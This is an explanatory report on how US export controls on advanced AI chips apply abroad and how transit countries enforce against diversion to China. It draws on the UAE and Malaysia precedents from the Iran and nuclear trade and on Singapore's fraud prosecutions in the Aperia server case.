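# How transit countries enforce against the diversion of AI chips to China

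## US chip export controls and the powers of a transit country

Export controls are laws that govern which goods, software and technical knowledge may go to which foreign buyers. The United States applies them to the most advanced AI chips, which companies use to train and run large AI models, and since October 2022 it has tried to keep the best of these chips out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules, which are called the Export Administration Regulations.

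The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes AI chips for the US designer Nvidia, other firms build them into servers (computers that hold several AI chips, commonly eight), and buyers in places such as Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates install the servers or sell them on. Some of the chips end up in China although the buyer declared another destination. This is called diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a user, use or country other than the one declared or licensed. A transit country here means any country that the chips pass through, or where someone buys or installs them, before they are diverted. US export law applies to the chips in all of these countries, but US officials have no police powers there, so Washington needs the help of other governments to enforce it.

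### How US law follows a chip abroad

US export law continues to apply to an item after it leaves the United States, whereas ordinary customs law deals with goods as they cross the country's own border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers all items of US origin "wherever located". The regulations apply to exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. A server that BIS had no objection to in Kuala Lumpur can therefore need a licence when its owner ships it to Shenzhen or sells it to another company in the same city.

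Goods made abroad can fall under the same rules in two ways. First, a foreign product is generally covered if controlled US components make up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. Second, and more important for AI chips, the foreign direct product rule covers a chip that is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that is made in a plant whose major equipment is such a product, even if no part of the chip was ever in the United States. The chips TSMC makes for Nvidia are the standard example. The version of this rule for advanced chips applies to shipments to any destination.

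The regulations are explicit that an item can be subject to US rules and still need no licence for a given shipment. Whether it needs one depends on the product, the destination, the recipient and the use.

### Licences, Country Groups and the Entity List

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, usually with conditions. BIS publishes in advance how it will treat different classes of application. An applicant facing a "presumption of denial" should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" means BIS has not indicated a likely outcome.

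Licence conditions can be heavy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter selling certain chips to China to certify that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users located in, or owned from, China or seven other places. Much of such a licence consists of promises about what a buyer will do later, which BIS has few ways to check directly.

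The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into Country Groups. A:5 is among the most favoured. D:5 holds the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for these purposes includes Hong Kong. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm operates. The requirement therefore covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company. After BIS stopped enforcing a later rule in 2025, some exporters could doubt whether this requirement still applied. Guidance dated 31 May (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) confirmed that it did. The legal commentary *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) treats the guidance as resolving that ambiguity.

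The Entity List names foreign parties that may receive US-controlled items only under a licence, which BIS often refuses. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. Foundries making chips for these companies, including foreign foundries, then needed a BIS licence before delivering them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. A listing requires no action by the government of the country where the company is located, so it is one of the few penalties Washington can impose abroad alone. Its weakness is that a listed company can trade through an affiliate with another name. In September 2025, BIS applied the restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed ones, but it then suspended that change for a year, to 9 November 2026, in its *One Year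 Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).

### The controls on China since October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2023 version added a limit on "performance density", which, according to the National Law Review, was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a banned one. Further rules on foreign-made goods followed in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that placed countries in tiers, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS opened a legal route to China for some chips. The November 2026 rule, in force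 since 19 November, formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, and for chips in some data centres that serve Chinese firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The legal route to China is open only to chips with a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second and a "total processing performance" below 21,000. Total processing performance is roughly how many trillion operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800 on that measure and qualifies, as does AMD's MI325X. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States by 15 January 2026, when the policy took effect. Morrison Foerster's list of the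 November changes includes none to this policy.

Under this policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications case by case only for exports from the United States, and still presumes denial for re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS may therefore license the export of an H200 from the United States to a buyer in Shenzhen, but it would presume to deny a licence to send an identical chip there from Malaysia. The presumption of denial also applies to Chinese-owned firms outside China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could get a licence to receive H200s in China, but a ByteDance subsidiary in Malaysia would probably be refused one.

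Sales under the policy started slowly and then stopped. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July 2026 that exports of H200s to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, and gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that Beijing had been restricting imports, with around 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval. So in late 2026 Chinese policy is part of what keeps H200s out of mainland China. Chips above the limits, such as the B200, have no comparable legal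 route, so smugglers have most to offer buyers of those chips.

### One server from seller to Chinese user

Suppose a Chinese company wants a server full of B200s, and an intermediary arranges to get one through Singapore and Malaysia.

If the seller is in California, US law governs the sale directly and US prosecutors can reach the people involved. If the seller is in Taiwan, Taiwanese export law applies, including a list of foreign parties to whom exporters need a permit to send strategic high-tech goods. US law also applies through the foreign direct product rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security states that complying with US rules is no defence under foreign law, and vice versa.

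The buyer is a company in Singapore, so Singapore's laws on fraud and customs declarations apply to what it tells the seller and the authorities. Under US law, the question is whether the sale needed a licence. Until 19 November 2026, a sale to a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia in practice needed no licence if the buyer had no Chinese parent and the server was really going to stay there. Since then, such a sale has generally needed one, with an exception for US-owned users. The intermediary therefore needed a buyer with no visible Chinese owner and a statement that the server would stay in Malaysia. If that statement was a lie told to the seller, it could be a crime in Singapore regardless of US law on chips.

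In one Singapore investigation, servers were "exported through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Such a stop makes no difference under US law, because BIS treats a shipment that passes through one country on the way to another as an export to the final country.

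Once the server is in a Malaysian data centre, it is subject to Malaysian customs law and the Strategic Trade Act, a 2010 law that controls the export, transit and transshipment of sensitive goods. If the data centre hands the server to another company in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer under US law.

The Chinese company can then use the server in two ways. The intermediary can ship it to China, which is a re-export that needs a US licence and also an export under Malaysian law. Once it arrives, the Chinese government has no interest in sending it back. Alternatively, the server can stay where it is while the Chinese company rents it over the internet. BIS took the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power remotely was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026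 rule now requires a licence where a data centre provides such access above a certain scale. The legality of some earlier rentals is in dispute, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about them "contestable". An openly agreed rental may still give the Malaysian authorities nothing to investigate, since no goods have left the country and nobody has necessarily lied.

### Why US agents cannot enforce the law themselves

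Governments fairly often make rules about conduct abroad, though other governments sometimes object. Under international law, however, they need a country's consent to enforce those rules on its territory. The Permanent Court of International Justice stated in the *Lotus* case of 1927 that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. An FBI agent in Singapore has no power to search a warehouse or arrest its owner, and a US search warrant has no force there.

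US statute authorises officials of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to investigate, demand information and check on goods outside the United States, but BIS's own rules commit them to act in line with the host country's laws "to the extent possible". Congress can authorise a US official to seek an inspection in Johor, Malaysia, but it cannot oblige anyone there to allow it.

Without local help, the United States can refuse future licences, put companies on the Entity List, or charge people and wait for them to travel. It can also request extradition, but extradition treaties generally require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Breaking a unilateral control, which one country imposes and others have no duty to enforce, may not be a crime where the suspect lives. A fraud charge is more likely to meet the requirement, because fraud is a crime almost everywhere.

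### What a transit country can do

The host government has all the powers that US agents lack, but it can use them only if its own law gives it a reason. The most widely available reason is dishonesty. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included fraud by false representation over the purchase of servers, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. A court can decide such a case without taking a view of US export policy, but prosecutors must prove that somebody lied, and the proof is often abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs explains that police needed records from the countries where the servers originated and ended up to check what companies had declared in Singapore.

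A government can make prosecution easier by requiring its own permit for exporting AI chips or moving them through its territory. Shipping without the permit is then an offence, whether or not anyone was deceived. The government can also list foreign companies that its exporters need its permission to supply, as Taiwan has done. And it can inspect free-trade zones, the areas near ports and airports where traders land, store and forward goods without paying import duty. These zones are outside the normal customs regime for tax purposes, but they are still the country's territory, and its officers can open boxes there if national law allows it.

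Finally, a transit country can let US officials in to carry out end-use checks. An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm who holds an exported item and how they use it. If it takes place after delivery, it is called a post-shipment verification. BIS carried out such a check at the company Megaspeed in Singapore on 24 June 2025, and the Singapore government describes the check as voluntary.

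Discussions of "cooperation" tend to conflate enforcing US law with enforcing domestic law in ways that help the United States, though the two commit a government to very different things. A transit country enforces US law if it stops a shipment simply because the US Bureau of Industry and Security forbids it. Singapore's statement of 12 November 2026 repeats that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account and does not condone evading them through fraud. When Singapore prosecutes that fraud, it is enforcing its own law, which also helps the United States. Local officials therefore choose the cases, local courts set the standard of proof, and a diversion scheme that breaks no local law goes unpunished.

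Hosting a check, by contrast, allows the United States to enforce its own rules. The host does not have to agree with those rules or prosecute anyone. BIS can see for itself whether the servers are where the buyer said they would be, and can respond by refusing a licence or listing a company. But it sees only what the host government and the company being checked agree to show, and either can refuse the next check.

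## Earlier US pressure on Dubai, Malaysia and Singapore over nuclear and Iran trade

The United States faced diversion through transit countries long before anyone smuggled AI servers. In the 2000s, buyers in Libya, Pakistan and Iran were buying centrifuge parts, aircraft components and ordinary computers, and much of the trade ran through Dubai and Malaysia. US officials pressed both governments to pass export control laws, and both did. What happened next is unusually well documented because WikiLeaks later published many of the US embassy cables.

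### The Khan network in Malaysia and Dubai

Abdul Qadeer Khan, the leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear programme, also sold enrichment technology to other countries, mainly gas centrifuges. These fast-spinning cylinders help separate the uranium isotope needed for a bomb. Khan agreed to supply Libya with an enrichment plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which meant buying or making about a million parts, according to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux*.

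Some of the parts came from Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company that also made components for cars and the petroleum industry. Khan's associate B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, arranged the work. SCOPE made more than 25,000 parts for one Dubai company, according to Fox News' *Police*, which summarises a Malaysian police report. The Wisconsin Project's *United Arab Emirates Transshipment Chronology* lists four SCOPE shipments to Dubai in 2002 and 2003. On 4 October 2003, officials in the Italian port of Taranto examined a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, and confiscated five containers bound for Libya, according to the police report, which Iran Watch reproduces.

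CIA and MI6 officers took the case to the head of Malaysia's Special Branch on 10 November 2003, according to the summary of the Royal Malaysia Police's *Malaysia Police Report into AQ Khan network* (2004). The case was awkward because a son of the Malaysian prime minister owned SCOPE. The police cleared the company, which said that its customer had misled it about the purpose and destination of the parts. They then detained Tahir under the Internal Security Act, which allowed indefinite detention without trial, Dawn reported. Malaysia had little other law to use. In its 2004 report to the United Nations, it conceded that it had no comprehensive export controls on goods for weapons of mass destruction, according to Stephanie Lieggi of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

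Dubai had served the network for longer. In 1994 or 1995 Tahir allegedly sent two containers of centrifuge components through Dubai to Iran for $3 million. The UAE had no export control law either, but few states had comprehensive controls before April 2004, as Dunne (2012) notes in *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*. That month the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to control goods that could help build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. From then on, US diplomats asking the UAE and Malaysia for an export control law could point to an existing UN obligation.

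### Iran trade and the 2007 threat to the UAE

The UAE had reasons to delay. Dubai's port at Jebel Ali is the largest transit hub in the Middle East, and its free zone lets foreigners own companies outright. Iran took 17 percent of the UAE's re-exports in 2010, by Dunne's figures. In a March 2006 cable published by WikiLeaks (2006), US diplomats wrote that the UAE might also fear an Iranian blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, through which all its oil exports passed. They thought Dubai's officials were probably worried that an angry Iran would stop using the emirate's ports. The diplomats doubted that Iran would do so, because it had no cheaper way of getting goods to its port of Bandar Abbas.

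Some of the Iran-bound trade closely resembled today's server cases. According to the US Commerce Department, as cited in the Wisconsin Project's chronology, the UAE company Super Net Computers ordered servers, motherboards and computer chassis from the United States from 2001 to 2003 and forwarded them to Iran.

The UAE told the United Nations in December 2004 that it expected to finish a draft export control law "in the very near future". There was still no law on 1 July 2006, when the US ambassador asked Dubai's ruler, Mohammed bin Rashid, who was also the UAE's prime minister, whether the cabinet could pass one before its recess on 10 July. The head of Dubai's ports and customs began to explain how hard it was to control re-exports to Iran. The U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi's *VP/PM Mohammed bin Rashid on Counterproliferation, Iraq Concerns* (2006) reports that the ruler interrupted him to say,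 "We can make the law and control what we can," but gave no date.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then made a public threat. On 26 February 2007, its *Country Group C* (2007) proposed a new category for "Destinations of Diversion Concern". The criteria included a large volume of transit trade, inadequate export controls and a government unwilling or unable to help the United States intercept goods. Another criterion was that the government was "not directly involved" in diversion, so BIS had in mind governments that tolerated the trade rather than ran it. Exporters to a listed country could expect to need more licences, wait longer for them and face more refusals. The notice named no country, but Dunne has no doubt that the UAE was the target and writes that most observers regard the proposal as the tipping point.

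The UAE reacted within weeks. On 12 March its economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qasimi, said the government was approving a law written with the US Commerce Department and that she was "very confident" the UAE would stay out of Group C, according to Inside Trade's *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S* (2007). The cabinet approved a draft later that month. Christopher Padilla, the Commerce official who had signed the notice, then told colleagues that BIS would leave the UAE out of the group, according to a *Financial Times* article that Burns (2007) quotes.

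Washington had lifted the threat in return for a draft law. The UAE's president issued Federal Law No. 13 only on 31 August, according to WAM's *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control* (2007). The law took effect the next day, and Iran denounced it almost at once.

### What the UAE enforced after 2007

Dunne judges the offences in the UAE law "reasonably comprehensive" and comparable in scope to the European Union's. But the law referred to an annexed table of strategic goods that was not attached, and it left the licensing procedure to later regulations. The UAE made 14 minor changes to the law within a year, which Dunne takes as a sign that the government may have rushed the first version to relieve US pressure. When he wrote in March 2012, four and a half years after the law took effect, the UAE had still not formally published a control list or adopted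 the regulations.

In 2008 UAE officials told the Americans that they lacked the expertise to apply the law and found its licensing process confusing, according to a cable from the U.S. State Department (2008). They also complained that US tips about shipments came too late and without the follow-up information they needed to make a legal case, the U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi (2008) reported in February. In another cable that year, the U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi (2008) reported an official's complaint that for every shipment the two sides discussed, "another 100 are likely moving ahead".

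The UAE did stop shipments. In August and September 2008 its authorities impounded aluminium tubes from Malaysia and aluminium sheets from China, and seized titanium sheets on their way from China to Iran. In July 2009 they seized a North Korean military cargo bound for Iran. They had much less success in court. A case over zirconium, a metal used in nuclear reactors, went to trial under the new law, and the court dismissed it. The head of Dubai State Security, Mohammed al-Qemzi, told US officials in June 2009 that the controls covered zirconium rods but the goods were a zirconium pipe, and that confused expert witnesses might have misled the judge. The case was then under appeal. The U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi (2009) also reported that the UAE had reservations about publicising prosecutions, in case publicity harmed its relations with other countries. This may partly explain why so little is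 known about its enforcement.

The best-known crackdown relied on other laws. After the Security Council tightened its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 1929, on 9 June 2010, the UAE used laws against money laundering and terrorist finance to close 41 bank accounts linked to parties named in the resolution. Dunne found that this was what the authorities had done, rather than shut down more than 40 companies for dealing in sensitive equipment, as the Dubai press had reported. The UAE also had less formal methods, such as cancelling a trader's visa or withdrawing a company's operating licence. These were quick and needed no control list, but they left few court decisions from which other traders could learn the limits.

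Smuggling through Dubai continued. In a press report quoted by the Export Law Blog, the deputy president of Dubai's Iranian Business Council said of the law, "It has virtually had no effect, to be honest." US officials were more hopeful because of cases whose details were classified. In 2013, however, an Iranian company and its two Dubai subsidiaries pleaded guilty in the United States to charges over more than $30 million of computer components sent to Iran. A year later, two men admitted illegally shipping $12 million of computer equipment to Iran through Dubai freight forwarders. They had falsely given the UAE as the destination. The FBI dated the scheme from 2005 to 2012, so the new law evidently did not deter them.

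### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

As Dubai tightened its controls, traffickers used Malaysian ports more, according to Lieggi. Typically, a buyer gave a US company false information about the end user and sent the goods through Malaysia to Iran. From August 2008 to the spring of 2010, the United States charged, convicted or sentenced defendants in at least six cases of military technology and equipment moving through Malaysia.

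Malaysia began work on an export control law in 2005, according to MASSA's *The Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. US experts helped draft it through a State Department programme that trains foreign governments in export control. When progress was slow, US ambassador James Keith complained in public, telling an audience in Washington in February 2009 that Malaysia needed "the political will to give priority to this set of policies".

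Malaysia's parliament passed the Strategic Trade Act on 5 April 2010, days before Prime Minister Najib Razak attended President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit in Washington. Najib wanted warmer relations with the United States and was scheduled to meet Obama. Lieggi counts the law among the "house gifts" that governments brought to the summit, and the Project 2049 Institute (2010) noted that observers read it as a last-ditch effort to avoid embarrassment. The government denied any connection, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, the official history by the trade ministry (MITI), traces the Act to Resolution 1540.

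Both accounts can be true. The resolution explains why Malaysia started drafting a law and why it took the form it did, since the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) ties the controls to weapons of mass destruction and to the country's "international obligations". The bill had been in preparation for five years, and the summit explains why it passed in that particular week.

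Offenders under Malaysia's export control law faced at least five years in prison, and courts could impose life imprisonment or death if their actions caused casualties, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls*. Diplomats based in Malaysia told Lieggi that enforcement would still be difficult. They expected officials to hesitate to block a shipment without clear proof that it was meant for a weapon, because high-tech exports were so important to the economy.

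Figures on early prosecutions are hard to find, but permits are better documented. An undated presentation by MITI records 22,350 permits approved since 2011, 603 registered companies and 372 training and outreach programmes. It also lists investigation and prosecution among the ministry's challenges, citing the need to train investigators and the high cost of holding goods. Later changes to the law suggest that the problem lasted. Since June 2022, offenders have been able to pay a sum of money instead of being prosecuted for some offences, including exporting without a permit, according to Singapore Customs' *STA 2010 Regulatory Updates* (2022). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia* summarises proposals to formally recognise the ministry's technical officers as experts in court, to protect their credibility as witnesses. The UAE had lost its zirconium case because of much the same weakness.

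Singapore needed less persuading to adopt export controls. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act took effect in January 2003, about nine months before the seizure of the *BBC China*. Malaysia was only the second country in Southeast Asia to adopt such controls, according to Conventus Law (2017). Singapore still did not grant every US request. When US prosecutors sought four employees of the Singapore company Corezing in an export case, a Singapore court allowed the extradition of two in August 2012 and refused the other two, the Export Law Blog reported. At Washington's request, Malaysia arrested another suspect in the case, an Iran-based man who had travelled there, under its extradition treaty with the United States.

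### The 2010 law on "destinations of diversion concern"

Congress wrote the 2007 idea into the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act, which became law on 1 July 2010 and is codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The Director of National Intelligence had to report within 180 days, and at least annually after that, on every country whose government was allowing the diversion of sensitive goods to Iran. If the President found that a government was allowing "substantial" diversion, he had to designate the country a Destination of Diversion Concern. Exporters would then need a licence to send it the kinds of goods being diverted to Iran, and BIS or the State Department would refuse applications by default.

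The law gave the President two ways to avoid this. He had to designate a country only if he himself made the finding, and he could put off the licence requirement for 12 months if the country was taking steps to build up its export controls, intercept goods and enforce the UN resolutions on Iran.

No President had designated a country as of December 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions*. The report adds that some countries, such as the UAE, adopted or enforced laws "apparently to avoid designation".

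That may be right about some later enforcement, but it does not fit the dates of the laws themselves. The UAE passed its law in 2007 and Malaysia in April 2010, both before the US statute. The Dubai press had also reported the closure of the 41 bank accounts by 21 June 2010, ten days before the statute became law. The bill was already before Congress, so it may have added to the pressure, but the Security Council resolution is the simpler explanation. The fact that the US statute's penalty has not been used is ambiguous evidence, because governments may have behaved well enough to avoid it, or successive Presidents may have been unwilling to impose it on a friendly country.

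### Whether the threats worked

The main evidence that threats worked comes from February and March 2007. The UAE had been promising a law since 2004, and its cabinet approved one within about a month of the Group C notice. The timing is very unlikely to be a coincidence. But the UAE also wanted better relations with Washington. A year earlier, opposition in Congress had forced a state-owned Dubai company to sell its newly acquired US port operations, and the two governments had been negotiating a free trade agreement. The known pressure on Malaysia was milder, consisting of public criticism, help with drafting and the prospect of a presidential meeting.

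The threat led the UAE to pass a law, but Dunne argues that serious progress on institutions came after 2008, because of the country's plan to build nuclear power stations. Foreign suppliers had to be confident that reactor technology would not leak to the UAE's neighbours, so the government promised "the highest standards of non-proliferation" and set up a nuclear regulator and a central export control office. Pressure mattered less from then on, because the UAE needed a working system to get the reactors it wanted.

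Analysts disagree about why enforcement stayed weak. Dunne mainly blames a lack of capacity. He argues that the UAE was trying to build in a few years what had taken the United States and Europe decades, with a far larger share of transit cargo, and that the gaps did not stop it from enforcing UN resolutions on Iran. The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* accepts that capacity was weak, but adds that a lack of political will may have contributed. The speed of the bank account closures in June 2010 gives the Stimson view some support, since it shows that the authorities could move fast when they chose to. But closing the account of a company on a UN list takes much less skill than proving in court the intended use of an item such as a metal pipe.

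The laws did not permanently settle the matter, and nineteen years after the UAE passed its law, Washington was again warning other governments not to ignore trade with Iran. On 24 August 2026, the US Treasury announced a new campaign against "enablers" of Iran's trade in third countries, as described in King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Escalation Targets Third Countries Supporting Iran Trade* (2026).

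### How far the precedent applies to AI chips

Much of the old pattern has returned with AI chips, including false end-user statements, trading companies in a busy hub, and the threat of tighter licensing for a whole country. The main difference is the legal basis. The UAE and Malaysia were carrying out duties that the Security Council had placed on every state. No UN resolution supports the limits on AI chips for China, which are unilateral, and none is likely to because China has a veto in the Security Council.

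In 2006, US officials asked the UAE to inspect a container in transit to Iran that they suspected held US-made aluminium sheet. The aluminium was not on any international control list, and the officials supplied no evidence that it was for a weapons programme. The UAE refused. It suggested that the US Navy intercept the ship in the Gulf, and that Washington obtain a Security Council resolution, which would give "every other port in the world" a justification for removing such containers. US officials cited the episode as an example of their difficulties with UAE export control, but Dunne sees the US request as an attempt to make the UAE enforce US law.

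Dubai's police chief was blunter in 2010, calling bilateral sanctions illegal and saying that Dubai would not enforce them. In practice the UAE was more flexible. According to Dunne, it would detain and return US goods shipped directly from the United States in breach of US controls, but it normally let them continue if they had come through a third country. Under that practice, the UAE would normally have let through a server built in Taiwan and sold through Singapore.

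Malaysia made a similar distinction in March 2025, when AI servers first became an issue there. Its trade ministry said that AI chips were not on the list of goods controlled under the Strategic Trade Act, and that the European Union and most countries with such laws did not control them either, according to The Star's *No violation of STA 2010 in recent Nvidia case* (2025). US diplomats had worked for years to get Malaysia to pass the Act, but it did not yet cover the chips that now worried them. Malaysia introduced a permit for the chips four months later, but had to use a weapons-of-mass-destruction provision of the Act to do so, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025).

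The transit countries' own interests also differ. The UAE feared an Iranian bomb for its own reasons, so it had a motive to stop centrifuge parts even when the trade was profitable. Singapore and Malaysia have no comparable fear of a Chinese company training an AI model.

The UAE's nuclear power programme is probably a closer parallel than the Group C threat. The country built up its controls when it needed foreign suppliers' trust to get reactors, and it now wants advanced chips, which also depend on that trust. According to Arnold & Porter's *Moving up the Country Ladder* (2026), BIS moved the UAE into the favoured Country Group A:5 in July 2026, nineteen years after proposing Group C for countries it did not trust.

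## Singapore: fraud charges over servers sent to Malaysia

Singapore has controlled exports of strategic goods since 2003, but those controls do not generally cover AI chips. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025) explains that the controls follow UN sanctions and lists agreed by groups of exporting countries. The US limits on AI chips are unilateral, so a Singapore company that ships an Nvidia server to Malaysia normally needs no strategic goods permit. When Singapore prosecutes people over such servers, it charges them with fraud, alleging that they lied about the servers.

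### Singapore's position on other countries' controls

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular AI assistant, US officials began asking whether it had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through Singapore. On 1 February 2025, Singapore's trade ministry said it expected US companies, including Nvidia, to comply with US export controls and Singapore's laws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *MTI statement on whether DeepSeek acquired US export-controlled Nvidia chips*.

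Singapore looked suspicious partly because Nvidia billed 22 percent of its third-quarter sales there (Tan, 2026, *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*). On 18 February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's revenue. The rest of the billing was for goods that never entered the country. This countered the claim that Singapore held large numbers of missing chips, but it also meant that Singapore's customs officers could never inspect most of what Singapore companies were buying.

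AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that Tan See Leng also promised to investigate companies that used deception to evade export controls they were "subject to". He accepted that US rules bind some companies in Singapore but did not commit Singapore to enforcing them. The home affairs and law minister, K. Shanmugam, made the same distinction on 3 March, telling reporters that "we can only enforce our domestic laws", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025).

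The government's wording has since become a little narrower. In April 2025 it said that it did not condone businesses "deliberately using their association with Singapore" to get around other countries' controls. On 12 November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs said that it did not condone companies doing so "through fraud or dishonest practices", and said explicitly that Singapore does not enforce unilateral controls. The change may be accidental, and the government had only ever threatened to punish companies that got around the controls dishonestly.

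### The raids and first charges in 2025

*Singapore charges three with fraud in cases reportedly linked to smuggling* (Lim, 2025) reports that police and customs officers raided more than 20 locations and arrested nine people on 26 February 2025. The next day prosecutors charged three of them with fraud. Alan Wei Zhaolun was the chief executive of Aperia International, a Singapore technology company, and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly controlled another company, Luxuriate Your Life.

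Shanmugam told reporters that two US server makers, Dell and Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them to Malaysia. He thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips and did not know whether they had gone on from Malaysia. He said that the police had acted on an anonymous tip-off and that the United States had made no request. But he asked the United States and Malaysia for information, and offered to support any US investigation if the servers did contain controlled items.

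But Singapore was under pressure at the time. In January, US lawmakers had singled it out in a letter urging strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China. The tip-off may well have been what Shanmugam said it was, but this pressure gave the government good reason to take it seriously.

On 6 March prosecutors added a second fraud charge against both Wei and Woon, so that each man faced one charge per supplier, and accused Li of involvement in the unauthorised use of a bank account (The Star, *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud*, 2025). A week later they valued the transactions at more than US$390 million (Chambers, *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips*). Li's lawyer opposed keeping him in custody. Prosecutors replied that Li, his spouse and a nominee shareholder of one of the companies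 were closely associated and might collude, and the judge sided with the prosecution (Singapore Law Watch, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*).

### The wider charges of 2026

More than a year later, on 2 April 2026, prosecutors also charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, with conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell. By then the investigation had covered 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

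In July prosecutors added a third supplier, the Taiwanese company Asus, to the case and charged companies for the first time: Luxuriate Your Life and the three members of the Aperia Group (Aperia International, A-Speed Infotech and Aperia Cloud Services (II)). Wei allegedly put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a bungalow worth S$55 million (about US$43 million). Police barred its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

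On 13 November prosecutors turned to Aperia's customers and charged Shi Bingzhe, an officer of Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The two companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and Shi faces one charge for each transaction, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, 917 servers would hold about 7,300 chips. Boult (2026) values the purchases at more than US$100 million in *Singapore Executive Faces Money Laundering Charges in Nvidia-Linked Case*, a news item from an identity-checking company.

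All of these charges are allegations. The cases against the first four people were still pending on 13 November 2026. The table gives each defendant's last reported status.

| Defendant | Role at the time | Charges | Response or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering | Contests all charges |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | No plea by 1 July 2026 |
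| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia Group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering | No plea by 1 July 2026 |
| Li Ming | Alleged controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 3 others | No plea by 1 July 2026 |
| Aperia International | Server buyer | 5 of fraud | Contests all charges |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Server buyer | 2 of fraud | Contests all charges |
| A-Speed Infotech | Server buyer | 1 of fraud | Contests the charge |
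| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 of fraud | No plea reported |
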